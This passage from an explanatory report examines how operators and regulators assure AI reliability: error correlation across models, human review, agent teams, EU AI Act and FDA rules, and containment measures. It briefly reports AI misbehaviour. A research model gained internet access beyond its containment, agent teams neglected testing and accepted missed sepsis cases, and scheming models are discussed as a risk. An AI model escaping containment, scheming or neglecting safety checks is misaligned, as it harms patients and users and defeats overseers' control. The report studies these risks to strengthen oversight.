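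Engineers can then extend their confidence in stages, which Bloomfield and Rushby call bootstrapping. A new aircraft type may fly only 100,000 hours in its first year. With the tenfold multiplier, 10,000 hours of testing are enough to start, and each year without a failure justifies flying more hours the next. The earliest passengers take a greater risk per flight than later ones. The method depends on the future being like the past, so engineers must justify every software update.

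The first step cannot be done for a learned model, because nobody can examine its parameters and become 95% confident that it has no faults. The method can still work for a short, conventionally programmed guard, such as a limit on how much money the model can move.

### Structured arguments and METR's review

When no single test is enough, developers can set out all their reasons for trusting a system in an assurance case, the general form of the safety case that Waymo prepares. It starts from a main claim, such as "this system will very rarely cause serious harm", and divides it into smaller claims until each rests on a piece of evidence. Writing the argument down lets an outsider find any step that fails, but it produces no new evidence. Littlewood and Strigini found that combining several modest sources of evidence, such as a good development process and a long test without failures,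 raises confidence only modestly.

AI companies have begun to publish something similar about catastrophic risks, where they can't wait to observe a failure rate. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Bowman, Wagner and colleagues argued that the risk of Anthropic's models acting on their own in ways that contribute to a catastrophe was "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic released it with a review by METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models. Anthropic's February 2026 report argued that its models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim.

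In its next report, in August 2026, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend) from "very low" to "low". It noted that the evidence could still plausibly support "very low", so the rating depends partly on judgement.

More tests may do little to settle whether a model is misaligned if they are poor at detecting misalignment. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model is misaligned, and that 99% of well-behaved models would pass a set of tests, but so would 90% of misaligned ones. Passing then lowers the chance that the model is misaligned only from 10% to about 9%. Repeating the same tests a million times would hardly help if a misaligned model that passes once passes every time.

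An argument from limited capabilities avoids this problem, because a model that can't carry out a harmful plan is safe whatever its aims. But updates weaken this argument more than any other, because each new model is meant to be more capable than the last. The argument gets weaker even if the new model behaves exactly as the old one did.

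## Do repeated runs, second models and human reviewers catch the errors?

When nobody can show that a model's errors are rare enough, an operator can still try to catch them before they do harm. The operator can run the model several times and compare the answers, or have a second model or a person check the output. These checks catch an error only if another run, the second model or the person doesn't make the same error.

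### Averaging removes only random error

Suppose a doctor asks a chatbot four times for the dose of a drug. The right dose is 100 mg, and the chatbot answers 100, 120, 120 and 140 mg. The average answer is 120 mg, so the bias is 20. The variance, which is the average squared distance of the answers from their own average, is 200. The average squared distance from the right dose is (0 + 400 + 400 + 1,600)/4 = 600, which is exactly the bias squared plus the variance:

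error = bias² + variance

The formula holds for any set of answers. Each answer's difference from the truth is its difference from the average answer plus the average answer's difference from the truth. Squaring this sum gives two squares and a cross term, and the cross term averages to zero because the answers' differences from their own average do. The average squared error is therefore the variance, which measures random error, plus bias², which measures systematic error.

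If these figures are typical of the chatbot, averaging *n* independent runs cuts the variance to 200/*n* but leaves bias² at 400. Five runs would reduce the expected error from 600 to 440, and no number of runs would bring it below 400.

Nobody can average a yes and a no, but an operator can take a majority vote. If each run is right 80% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that at least three runs out of five are right is

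10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.94

*The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) says majority voting works well when the voters do better than chance and their errors are not highly correlated. If each run has only a 40% chance of answering a misleading question correctly, a majority vote of five runs lowers accuracy to 32%. If the model gives the same wrong answer in every run, the vote returns that answer too. A five-run vote raises a model's accuracy from 80% to 94% if each run independently has an 80% chance of getting any question right, but leaves it at 80% if the model always fails the same fifth of the questions.

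An operator who sees five matching answers can't tell whether the model is right or consistently wrong. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed answers from three OpenAI models to hard science questions with four options. Students had collected the answers by asking each model the same question 50 times. In 77% of cases, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer in at least 80% of its runs, and 48% of those answers were wrong. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini was less consistent but about as accurate. Newer models do much better on such questions, so the 48% is out of date, but the experiment shows that agreement between runs can be weak evidence that an answer is right. Part of the agreement came from a tendency to pick options in certain positions, so shuffling the options between runs would expose some errors that repeating the identical question would miss.

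### How random the errors are

The value of repeated runs depends on how much of a model's error is random. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) measured this for Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 models. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, repairs to real software, and questions about safety, such as whether the model would accept changes to its training objectives. The researchers usually collected at least 30 answers to each question. For the multiple-choice tests, they used ten sets of worked examples and ran the model three times with each.

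Error-incoherence is the total variance over a set of questions divided by the total error. It is 0 if a model makes the same errors in every run and 1 if its errors are entirely random. Because it measures the share of error that comes from variance, it can rise even while a model's total error falls.

The researchers' firmest finding is that errors were more random when models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions usually need more reasoning, so they also compared answers to the same question. Answers with longer than usual reasoning varied more than those with shorter reasoning, but were about equally accurate.

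The effect of model size was mixed. On easy general-knowledge questions, the errors of larger Qwen3 models were less random than those of smaller ones. On the hardest questions, errors stayed about as random or became slightly more so as the models grew, though this trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small models to imitate a step-by-step procedure for finding the lowest point of a curved surface. As these models got bigger, bias fell faster than variance, so random error made up a larger share of what remained.

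Averaging up to 32 answers from o4-mini reduced variance in inverse proportion to the number of answers and left bias unchanged, as the formula predicts. But Hägele and colleagues point out that an agent usually can't average its actions, because it can't return the world to its earlier state and try again.

Hägele and colleagues predict that AIs will "sometimes cause industrial accidents (due to unpredictable misbehavior)" but will be less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently. They give the example of an AI that means to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the reactor melts down.

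### Disputes about the "hot mess"

A model can have a high error-incoherence score and still make very few errors. Suppose it picks one answer to a yes-or-no question and is right in a share *p* of its runs. With error measured by squared distance, the variance is 2*p*(1 − *p*) and the total error is 2(1 − *p*), so the error-incoherence, which is the ratio of the two, is *p*. A model that is right 99 times out of 100 scores 0.99 on that question, and one that is always wrong scores 0.

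RobertM, a LessWrong contributor, makes a similar point in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would count as extremely incoherent, yet it might still be able to pursue a harmful goal. He also thinks the results on model size tend to count against the "Hot Mess" paper's emphasis, because in most experiments larger models' errors were no more random than those of smaller models.

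*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* questions the finding about long reasoning. On many questions, a long plausible argument can probably reach more of the answer options than a short one can. If so, the variation in answers between runs would come from the questions rather than the models. That would weaken any forecast about future AI based on the finding, but an operator would still have good reason to repeat the runs with the longest reasoning.

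Errors that look random may also need different remedies. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* suggests that an agent may lose track of something it read early in a long task, fail to look up a fact that was one step away, or have all the facts and still choose badly. Repeating the crucial information just before a decision should help only with the first. The post proposes this as a test but reports no results.

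More fundamentally, nobody can calculate bias without knowing the right answer, as Hägele and colleagues acknowledge. Right answers exist for multiple-choice tests and software but not for a business plan. Kinne (2026), in *The Blind Spot in AI Safety*, argues that the measure therefore misses what she calls epistemic drift, in which a model's outputs gradually stop matching reality while remaining consistent and passing the usual checks. Kinne has a commercial interest in the problem because she founded VeracIQ, which has a patent-pending method for detecting such drift.

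Her argument is sound where the right answers are missing or out of date. If doctors withdrew a treatment last month, a chatbot that always recommends it would still score perfectly against last year's answers. But with current answers, this error would show up as ordinary bias. Her main evidence is also weak. She cites a study of nearly 1,000 AI medical devices in which 43% of recalls came within a year of authorisation. This suggests that many of the recalled devices were inadequate from the start, not that they drifted.

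RobertM worries more about AI far more capable than today's. A system that consistently pursued a wrong goal could do much more harm than one that blundered at random, because its actions would all work towards the same result. Sohl-Dickstein, who co-wrote the paper, replies that the framework covers a model that secretly schemes, since its failures would count as bias. He would much rather face a powerful model whose errors are mostly variance, because its bad behaviour would be less likely to be consistent between copies or over time. He makes an exception for harmful goals that developers train into a model by mistake. He also apologises for sloppy writing in the team's blog post, and the team concedes in another reply that the word "coherence" caused confusion.

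Sohl-Dickstein is right about how the measure would classify a scheming model, but these experiments can't show how likely such a model is. They average over ordinary test questions, so bad behavior that occurred only in rare situations would hardly affect the result. Operators would also need a different check for such a model, because repeated runs can catch errors that vary from run to run, but copies of a model with a consistent wrong goal would all agree.

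### Second models share many of the errors

A second model can catch a systematic error if it doesn't make the same one. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the errors of 71 models on about 14,000 four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. With 349 models and a different set of questions, the figures were 42% and 13%.

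Errors overlapped more between models from the same company or with the same basic design, but also between accurate models, even those from different companies. An operator who replaces a weak checker with a strong one may therefore get one whose remaining errors are more like those of the model it checks.

Many more errors get through when a model and its checker tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose each is wrong on 20% of four-option questions, and an error gets through when both give the same wrong answer. If their errors are independent and their wrong answers are random among the three wrong options, errors get through on 0.2 × 0.2 × 1/3 ≈ 1.3% of questions. If they are still each wrong on 20%, but both wrong on the same 12% and give the same answer on 60% of those, errors get through on 7.2% of questions.

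Shared errors also distort test results when a model grades the answers. Kim and colleagues found that AI judges scored weaker models too high, because a judge marks a wrong answer as right if it would have given the same answer. The judges scored models stronger than themselves too low.

Using more models helps less than one would expect. If the errors of *k* models have an average correlation φ, the models are worth about

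*k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)φ)

independent votes. However large *k* gets, this never exceeds 1/φ.

| Average correlation | Worth of 5 models | Worth of 9 models | Worth of 1,000 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 9.0 | 1,000 |
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 5.0 | 9.9 |
| 0.39 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

The third row uses the correlation measured among nine models from seven developers in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026). The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. The panel was right on 72.0% of 1,000 items, and the best single model on 71.8%. Kohli estimates that nine independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, but if they had been independent, the expected number would have been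 less than one. When the panel was unanimous, it was still wrong 9% of the time.

Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed, so some of these "errors" are differences of opinion. But models also make many of the same errors on questions with more definite answers. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that the models that missed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, while the best model alone got 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but there was no way to tell which one from the votes alone.

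*Odds Law* (2026) proves how much shared causes of error limit the accuracy of a majority vote. Suppose misleading wording makes each model more likely to be wrong than right on 5% of questions. A majority vote of infinitely many such models would still get that 5% wrong, though a large enough vote would almost always be right on the other 95%.

If every model is wrong on the same question, no method of choosing among their answers can help. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 67 models a set of 330 mathematics problems and found that all of them failed on 17, or 5.2%. No vote among them could have scored above 94.8%. A standard statistical model based on the correlations between pairs of models predicted that all would fail on only 2.3%, so an operator who checks only how often pairs of models fail together can underestimate how often the whole panel does. Seventeen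 is a small number of questions, and some of these failures may reflect mistakes in the answer key.

Correlated errors also matter when organisations never intended to check each other. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers, each using a randomly chosen language model to pick the top quarter of applicants for interview. About 20% of applicants got no interviews. If the employers had chosen at random, only 0.3% (0.75^20) would have got none. When one employer's model wrongly rejects an applicant, the applicant is less likely to get an interview elsewhere than the number of employers suggests.

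### Choosing a checker that errs differently

A second model from a different developer may still make similar errors to the first. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) found that a checker from another model family did not share fewer errors with the original judge, contrary to the paper's prediction. Google's Gemma and a large Qwen model had more similar errors than two Qwen models of different sizes. Of the six arrangements tested, the one with errors least like the original judge's produced the largest gain when it replaced that judge (10 points), while the one with the most similar errors gained only three points.

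Choosing models that behave differently from one another seems to help modestly. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026), groups chosen this way gave fewer wrong answers than equally capable groups on all ten tests, by 0.2 to 4.3 per 100 questions. The largest reduction came on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test, where the selected groups also left 5.5 more questions per 100 unanswered and got slightly fewer right.

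Many operators ask another copy of the same model to review the work. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* reports that this helps but has systematic limits. It also warns that the appearance of AI output seems to be improving faster than its quality, especially where the work is hard to check. A reviewing model may also mistake that appearance for quality.

Programs that aren't language models, such as calculators or databases of court decisions, can be more independent checkers than a second model. They will not repeat a language model's misconception, but they can check only part of an answer. If a second model checks the rest, an operator can test it on a few hundred of the first model's known errors and count how many it catches. The operator also needs to count how often it flags correct answers, since a checker that flagged everything would catch every error.

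### Agents that leave problems to each other

A team of agents can also miss an error that one of them would have caught alone. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine, each with a project manager and eight programmers, all running the same Claude model. Each agent or team had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 a patient, but it could not do both. Meeting the 95% target meant treating at least 27 of the 28 sepsis patients in the test. Treating those 27 at $4,000 each and discharging the other 73 patients at $500 each would cost an average of $1,445. The agents therefore had to decide how many missed cases to accept to save money.

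The teams generally accepted more. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, teams caught a share of sepsis cases 59 percentage points lower than single agents did. The gap was 36 points with Claude Opus 4.7 and one point with Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, a news recommender that had to balance page views against misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points, compared with 12 to 17 for the other four models. A team's good result on one task is therefore weak evidence of how it will do on another, as is a test of a single agent for how a team will behave.

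Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the social psychologists' term for bystanders' tendency to do less in an emergency when others are present. Agents in teams mostly kept to their own part of the program. They were less likely than single agents to test the finished program on real data, and so less likely to discover that it missed patients. When they did discover this, they fixed it less often. Adjusting statistically for these three behaviours reduced the single agents' average advantage from 24 points to four.

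The explanation is less convincing for the news recommender, where the same behaviours consistently accounted for the gap with only one of the five models. A Claude model labelled the agents' behaviour, so some of the labels may be wrong.

Adding reviewers did not reliably close the gap, whether they were separate agents, the other programmers or the manager. Telling them to look for safety problems in the whole system didn't reliably help either. Teams improved most when one agent was responsible for the finished program's safety and allowed to change any file, and the manager wrote down the safety requirements before work began. Even then, teams using Claude Opus 4.6 remained eight points behind on the recommender. All the models tested were Anthropic's, so other companies' agents may behave differently.

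### What a human reviewer adds

People make more varied mistakes than language models do, which should make them useful checkers. Kohli applied the same calculation to human annotators and found that they were worth 5.8, 4.8 and 4.0 independent votes on three sets of questions, compared with 2.2, 2.4 and 2.5 for the models. Kelly and colleagues also found that people and models tend to struggle with different kinds of question.

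However, those people answered the questions themselves, while a reviewer usually sees the model's answer first. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, makes the reviewer more likely to repeat the model's errors, so the review is a less independent check.

Reliable models make this worse. If the bank's fraud model is right 99% of the time, a reviewer who approves every decision is also right 99% of the time, and may go a morning without seeing a mistake. Neither the reviewer nor the manager can tell from that record whether the reviewer is checking anything. A reviewer who handles mostly false alarms, as nurses do with some sepsis models, may instead learn to dismiss every alarm.

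Reviewers also introduce errors. Suppose the bank's model gets 100 of 10,000 payments wrong, and a reviewer who looks at all of them corrects 60 of these errors but wrongly reverses 1% of the 9,900 correct decisions. The reviewer has removed 60 errors and added 99, so the total rises to 139. Review reduces errors only if

*c* × *e* > *f* × (1 − *e*)

where *e* is the model's error rate, *c* is the share of errors that the reviewer corrects, and *f* is the share of correct decisions that the reviewer reverses. As *e* falls, *f* has to fall with it. With the same reviewer and a model that is wrong once in 1,000 payments, *f* would have to be below 0.06%.

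Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) list similar failures in *Keeping an Eye on AI*. Overseers may miss wrong outputs, fail to step in, or add their own errors and biases. In their view, the worst case is a badly designed arrangement that makes people responsible for preventing harm they have no real ability to prevent, which creates an illusion of control.

The policy scholar Ben Green argued in 2022 that many rules require people to oversee government algorithms in ways they can't, and that these rules then make faulty systems look acceptable. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls the overseer in such a system a "moral crumple zone". The overseer absorbs the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers. Both arguments matter more now that laws such as the EU's AI Act require human oversight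 of high-risk systems.

### Conditions that improve review

Gaube and colleagues set out what effective human oversight depends on, though they think researchers do not yet understand when it works. An overseer needs the knowledge to recognise an error, the time and information to look for it, and the power to correct it. The organisation also has to assign the job to particular people, much as Srinivasan and colleagues did with their safety lead. Otherwise a bank's reviewers may leave a problem to the auditors, who may assume the reviewers have already found it.

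Some tasks leave too little time for a person to help. A car on a motorway travels 90 metres in three seconds and needs another 75 metres to stop. A passenger who takes three seconds to look up and understand the danger will often be too late, so the car has to stop itself or stay off roads where it can't.

Office reviewers can also run short of time. If the bank sends 1% of its million daily payments to human reviewers and each review takes five minutes, it needs about 104 reviewers working eight-hour days. With 20 reviewers, each payment gets less than a minute. The bank would do better to send fewer payments and choose them well. In the earlier example, the 500 least confident decisions out of 10,000 included 70 of the 100 errors. A reviewer who checked only those 500, with the same accuracy as before, would correct 42 errors and add about four, reducing the total from 100 to 62.

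Reviewers can protect their independence by recording their own judgement before they see the model's. This takes longer, so it is better suited to diagnosing a patient from a scan than to approving thousands of card payments. It also produces a record of how often the reviewer and the model disagree, and which of them is right.

An operator can measure a reviewer's performance by planting known errors among the real cases. If a reviewer catches 120 of 200 planted errors, their true catch rate for errors of that kind is probably between 53% and 67%. Planting errors also makes errors more common, which gives the reviewer a reason to keep looking. But the planted errors have to resemble the model's real ones, and the operator can't plant kinds of error that no one has noticed yet.

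Gaube and colleagues also recommend that people study the system's results over days or weeks and be able to have it retrained or redesigned. A reviewer who sees one blocked petrol payment at 3 a.m. may reasonably let it stand, but someone who sees 400 in a month, nearly all from hospital staff, can recognise a systematic error and get it corrected.

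## What regulators require before and after release

If a reviewer notices that the bank's model keeps blocking hospital staff and tells a manager, the law determines whether the bank must correct the model or tell anyone outside the bank. Product-safety law traditionally requires checks on a design before sale, on the assumption that later copies will behave like the ones tested. This approach works well for kettles but less well for learned models, because suppliers update them often and even an unchanged model can get worse. Regulators have added duties that continue after release, but some of their rules are still written for a fixed product that seldom fails.

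### The EU's postponed rules

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. These are systems for uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, credit scoring and biometric identification, and AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices. The bank's fraud model is in neither group, because Annex III includes credit scoring but expressly excludes the detection of financial fraud. The rules would therefore give the nurse little help, though they might do more for someone wrongly rejected by a credit-scoring model.

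The duties for the listed uses were due to start on 2 August 2026. Technical standards and national authorities were not ready in time, so the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed the duties. The rules on risk management, accuracy and human oversight now start on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and on 2 August 2028 for products. As of December 2026, no provider (a company that develops a system and puts it on the market) has to follow them.

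It is less clear when the duties to monitor systems and report incidents take effect. These duties are in a different chapter of the Act, which the amendments did not postpone, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives 2 August 2026 as the starting date for incident reports. But the duties cover only high-risk systems, and the rules that define "high-risk" do not apply until 2027 or 2028, so the duties probably have little effect before then. The European Commission's guidance on monitoring plans is not due until 2 September 2027, which fits this reading.

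Systems already on sale get a longer exemption. If a provider sells the first unit before the deadline, it can keep selling that type and model under the old rules until it significantly changes the design. Only systems meant for public authorities must comply by a fixed date, 2 August 2030. Under the exemption, an unchanged design counts as an unchanged risk, although Vela and colleagues found that most of the unchanged models they tested got worse with age. The exemption also gives a provider a reason not to retrain a credit model that has drifted, because retraining might count as a significant change.

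### Risk management and accuracy

The Commission publishes the amended Act online, article by article. Its *Article 9* requires providers to manage risk throughout a system's life, in four steps:

1. Identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights.
2. Estimate how large they are, including under foreseeable misuse.
3. Look for further risks in the data collected after release.
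4. Remove risks through design as far as technically feasible, control the rest, and inform or train the organisations that use the system, which the Act calls deployers.

The Act requires the remaining risk to be "acceptable", so a system may still make some errors. Providers must also set "probabilistic thresholds" and then test the system against them before sale. The article does not specify how certain they must be that the system meets a threshold. Suppose two providers each promise that their system will reject fewer than 1% of creditworthy applicants. One tests its system on 300 such applicants and the other on 100, and neither finds a wrong rejection. By the rule of three, the first result supports the promise, while the second is compatible with a rate of 3%.

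Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy and consistent performance throughout the system's life. Providers must declare the accuracy level and the metric in the instructions. The aai-institute's engineering guide, *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity*, points out that the Act does not clearly define these terms.

A definition of acceptable performance would be hard to write. Suppose 5% of borrowers fail to repay. A model that predicts that everyone will repay is 95% accurate but useless. A model that catches 70% of the defaulters and wrongly rejects 10% of the borrowers who would repay is only 89% accurate, but a lender would much prefer it. The right balance between the two kinds of error depends on how bad each one is, and the lender and the rejected applicants will disagree about that.

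A declared figure describes the provider's test cases, not the customer's. Epic's sepsis model was right in 13% of its alarms at one health system and 26% at another, so a single true figure could still have misled most buyers. "Consistent" could mean either the same error rate from year to year or the same answer when the same person applies twice. A provider would help buyers more by declaring each error rate separately, with the number of cases and their source.

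### Oversight and who checks

Article 14 requires providers to design systems so that people can oversee them. An overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, notice anomalies, override its output, and stop it in a safe state. The article mentions automation bias, but requires only that providers enable overseers to "remain aware" of it. A hurried reviewer who is aware of the bias still has no more time, and the article doesn't require evidence that overseers catch errors. For remote biometric identification, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though the law allows exceptions for policing and border control.

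For most of the listed uses, the provider checks its own compliance. Under Article 43, an outside body takes part only if the system is biometric, and even then the provider can often choose self-assessment if it has followed official standards. AI in products goes through the product's existing assessment procedure. Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues argue in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* that relying on older product law leaves out risks specific to AI, and they question whether several of the procedures suit AI systems.

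A credit-scoring provider will therefore decide which risks are acceptable, set the test thresholds, and judge whether its system meets them. A regulator can examine the documents later. This falls well short of what Bloomfield and Rushby mean by assurance, because no independent reviewer has to find the provider's argument convincing before people rely on the system.

### Updates and monitoring after sale

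A "substantial modification" requires a new assessment. Under Recital 128, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, this includes any change that may affect whether the system complies. Almost any retraining might qualify, so under a strict reading, a lender's supplier that retrains its system every month would need 12 assessments a year.

The Act makes an exception for systems that continue to learn after sale, if the provider determined the changes in advance and included them in the first assessment. The wording fits a system that adapts automatically better than one that engineers retrain by hand each month, although the second is usually easier to control. A provider that expects to retrain its system, whether automatically or by hand, would be wise to describe its plans in the original documents.

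Article 72 also provides for change, by requiring providers to actively collect and analyse performance data for as long as the system is in use and check that it still meets the requirements. Where relevant, they must also study how it interacts with other AI systems. But the article sets no minimum sample size and no limit on how long a decline in performance may go undetected. Detecting a rise in the error rate from 2% to 3% takes about 3,800 labelled cases in each period. A provider that labelled 50 cases a quarter could document its monitoring well and still almost never detect such a rise.

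The Commission could remedy this in its guidance, which must include a template for monitoring plans. The original Act let it impose a binding template. To give providers more flexibility, the 2026 amendments removed that power, so providers will be able to depart from the template.

### When an error becomes a reportable incident

Under Article 73, providers must report serious incidents to the authorities. An incident is serious if an AI system's failure leads, directly or indirectly, to a death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. The provider must report as soon as it establishes that a causal link is reasonably likely, and within 15 days of learning of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for infrastructure disruption or a widespread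 breach of the law.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) proposes a familiar test of causation. A failure caused the harm if the harm would not, or probably would not, have happened without it. In one example, a system misreads a medical image and leads a doctor to choose the wrong treatment. Investigators can apply the test to a case like this if somebody notices the mistake.

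The test is harder to apply to an error rate. Suppose a system that ranks emergency calls is documented as wrongly giving low priority to 2% of life-threatening calls. Drift raises this to 3%, so among 10,000 such calls the system makes 300 mistakes instead of 200, and suppose each one harms the caller. If the failure is the individual mistake, there are 300 incidents to report. If the failure is the drop in accuracy, it caused about 100 of them, but nobody can tell which. The chance that the drop caused any particular incident is only one in three, so no single case passes a "more likely than not" test.

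The draft lists both misclassifications and significant drops in accuracy as examples of failures, so it doesn't settle whether a failure is a single error or a decline in overall accuracy. It also defines a malfunction partly as performance below what the provider stated, which would reward providers for stating low accuracy. But it warns against a strict distinction between "incident" and "malfunction", and its medical examples involve single wrong answers. The better reading is that a harmful mistake counts even when the overall error rate is as low as promised. Providers should also report a drop in accuracy when the total harm is clear, even if they can't identify the victims.

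Under the draft, providers would report interference with fundamental rights only if it is significant and on a large scale. A credit model that excludes people from certain neighbourhoods would qualify, but one wrongly refused loan probably would not. No single applicant can see such a pattern, so the provider has to look for it by comparing groups. *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* argues that the Act's threshold for a "serious" incident is vague and that authorities are unlikely to interpret it uniformly.

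After reporting a failure, the provider must investigate it and must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could hide the cause. A provider that runs its own model can save a copy before repairing it, but one that builds on another company's hosted model may find that the supplier has already replaced the version that failed.

The Act does not require reports of near misses. Waymo's cars hurt nobody when they drove into closed freeway lanes, so a regulator relying on a definition like the Act's would not have received a report.

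### Planned changes to medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more developed procedure for products that change. Normally, a manufacturer that significantly changes a medical device has to apply to the FDA again. In 2022, Congress let manufacturers get approval for future changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan. The FDA's guidance of December 2024 explains how to write one for AI. For a program that looks for tumours in chest X-rays, the process would go roughly like this:

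1. The manufacturer describes each change it intends to make, such as retraining the program for a new type of scanner.
2. It writes a protocol for the change. This covers which images it will collect, how it will retrain and test the program, what score the new version must reach, and how it will release the update and inform users.
3. It assesses the benefits and risks of each change, and of all the changes together.
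4. It submits the plan with its application for the device, and the FDA reviews both.
5. When the new scanner arrives, the manufacturer follows the protocol. If the new version passes, the manufacturer can release it without another application. If it fails, the plan does not permit its release.

A change outside the plan goes through the normal rules. The FDA therefore accepts that a product will change, as long as someone can describe the changes beforehand. This approach suits a program with one task and a measurable result, but it suits a general language model badly because an update may alter the model's answers on every subject at once. A manufacturer whose device depends on a supplier's hosted model can't promise how that model will change unless the supplier agrees to keep the version fixed.

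The choice of test also matters over several updates. If a test allows each version to find a share of tumours two percentage points lower than the previous version did, five updates could reduce that share from 90% to 80%, even though every version passed. A protocol can prevent this by comparing each new version with the one the FDA originally reviewed.

A plan does not detect changes in patients or hospitals, and it cannot make up for a weak first review. Many devices reach the US market because they are similar enough to one already on sale. Kinne objects that this tests resemblance to another device, not whether the results match clinical reality. She cites the 2025 study in *JAMA Health Forum* of nearly 1,000 AI devices, in which devices that had not gone through clinical trials made up a disproportionate share of those recalled. This fits her objection, though devices with and without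 trials may also differ in other ways.

The study's best-known figure is that 43% of recalls came within a year of authorisation. This doesn't by itself show that the first year is much more dangerous than later ones. The figure is a share of recalls, not of devices, and many AI devices are new, so they have had little time for a late recall. Suppose the FDA authorises devices at a steady rate for five years, and a device's risk of recall never changes with age. The average device has then been on sale for 2.5 years, including 0.9 years within its first year. First-year recalls would therefore make up 0.9/2.5, or 36%, of the total, compared with the actual 43%. The figure does show that problems often appear soon after release, so monitoring has to be ready by then.

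### Bank rules and bought-in language models

In *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance*, Aldridge and Krawciw (2026) trace banks' current practice in managing "model risk" mainly to SR 11-7, guidance that US bank supervisors issued in 2011 after the financial crisis. Under this guidance, people independent of a model's builders should examine whether its design is sound, and the bank should monitor the model in use and compare its predictions with what happened.

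This approach assumes that models will sometimes be wrong. According to Aldridge and Krawciw, it also assumes that a validated model stays stable until the next review. If a bank validates a supplier's language model in January and the supplier replaces it in March, the bank could spend ten months using a model its validators have never seen.

Much of the approach still applies to a language model bought from a vendor. Even without access to the model's parameters, the bank can have independent staff test the model on the bank's own cases, record where it uses the model, and compare answers with outcomes where there are any. It can also forbid uses that the validators have not tested.

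The check on design works poorly for language models. A validator can ask why a credit formula includes income and whether its weight is reasonable. A language model's supplier rarely discloses the training data, and the validator can't tell from the parameters why the model gave an answer, so the validator has to rely more on testing.

Aldridge and Krawciw describe a hypothetical hedge fund that trades on signals from a supplier's language model. The supplier upgrades the model, and the strategy's returns change, but no alarm sounds because each part of the system still works. A contract could prevent this by requiring the supplier to announce updates and keep the old version available, so that the customer can run both versions on the same cases. A small lender may lack the bargaining power to get such terms.

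They also report that 88% of the finance professionals they surveyed had no working governance framework for AI agents. This is weak evidence about the industry because it comes from an informal LinkedIn poll of people who chose to answer. Their count of official filings is stronger evidence. Of 75 large US money managers that disclosed using AI, 24 reported a formal policy for governing it, though some of the other 51 may have policies they did not mention. The count covers money managers rather than banks, whose supervisors have asked for such controls since 2011.

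### OpenAI's emergency stop

The most capable models can do harm before release, a problem that the other regimes barely consider. OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which the company published in November, describes what it changed.

OpenAI now runs its most advanced training without a live internet connection, and its strongest models continually test the containment for weaknesses. It also requires safety cases and a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and again before public release. A central system can stop model output from a training or evaluation job within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

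Thirty-five seconds is a fast response for a company, but software can do a lot in that time. If a job ran 1,000 copies of a model and each wrote 100 tokens a second, they would produce 3.5 million tokens before they stopped. The delay before the order to halt probably matters more. If a monitor took ten minutes to raise the alarm, the halt itself would account for only about 5% of the total delay. A halt also cannot recall messages already sent outside the company. A 35-second halt is still an improvement on a stop that depends on finding the right engineer at night, and OpenAI has specified it precisely enough for an outsider to test.

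These measures are more clearly designed for a system that changes and may fail than any of the public regimes are. Their weakness is that OpenAI writes the rules, judges its own safety cases and can change both. It would be useful to add Barkett and colleagues' proposal that the people who can halt a system should be independent of those who can release it.

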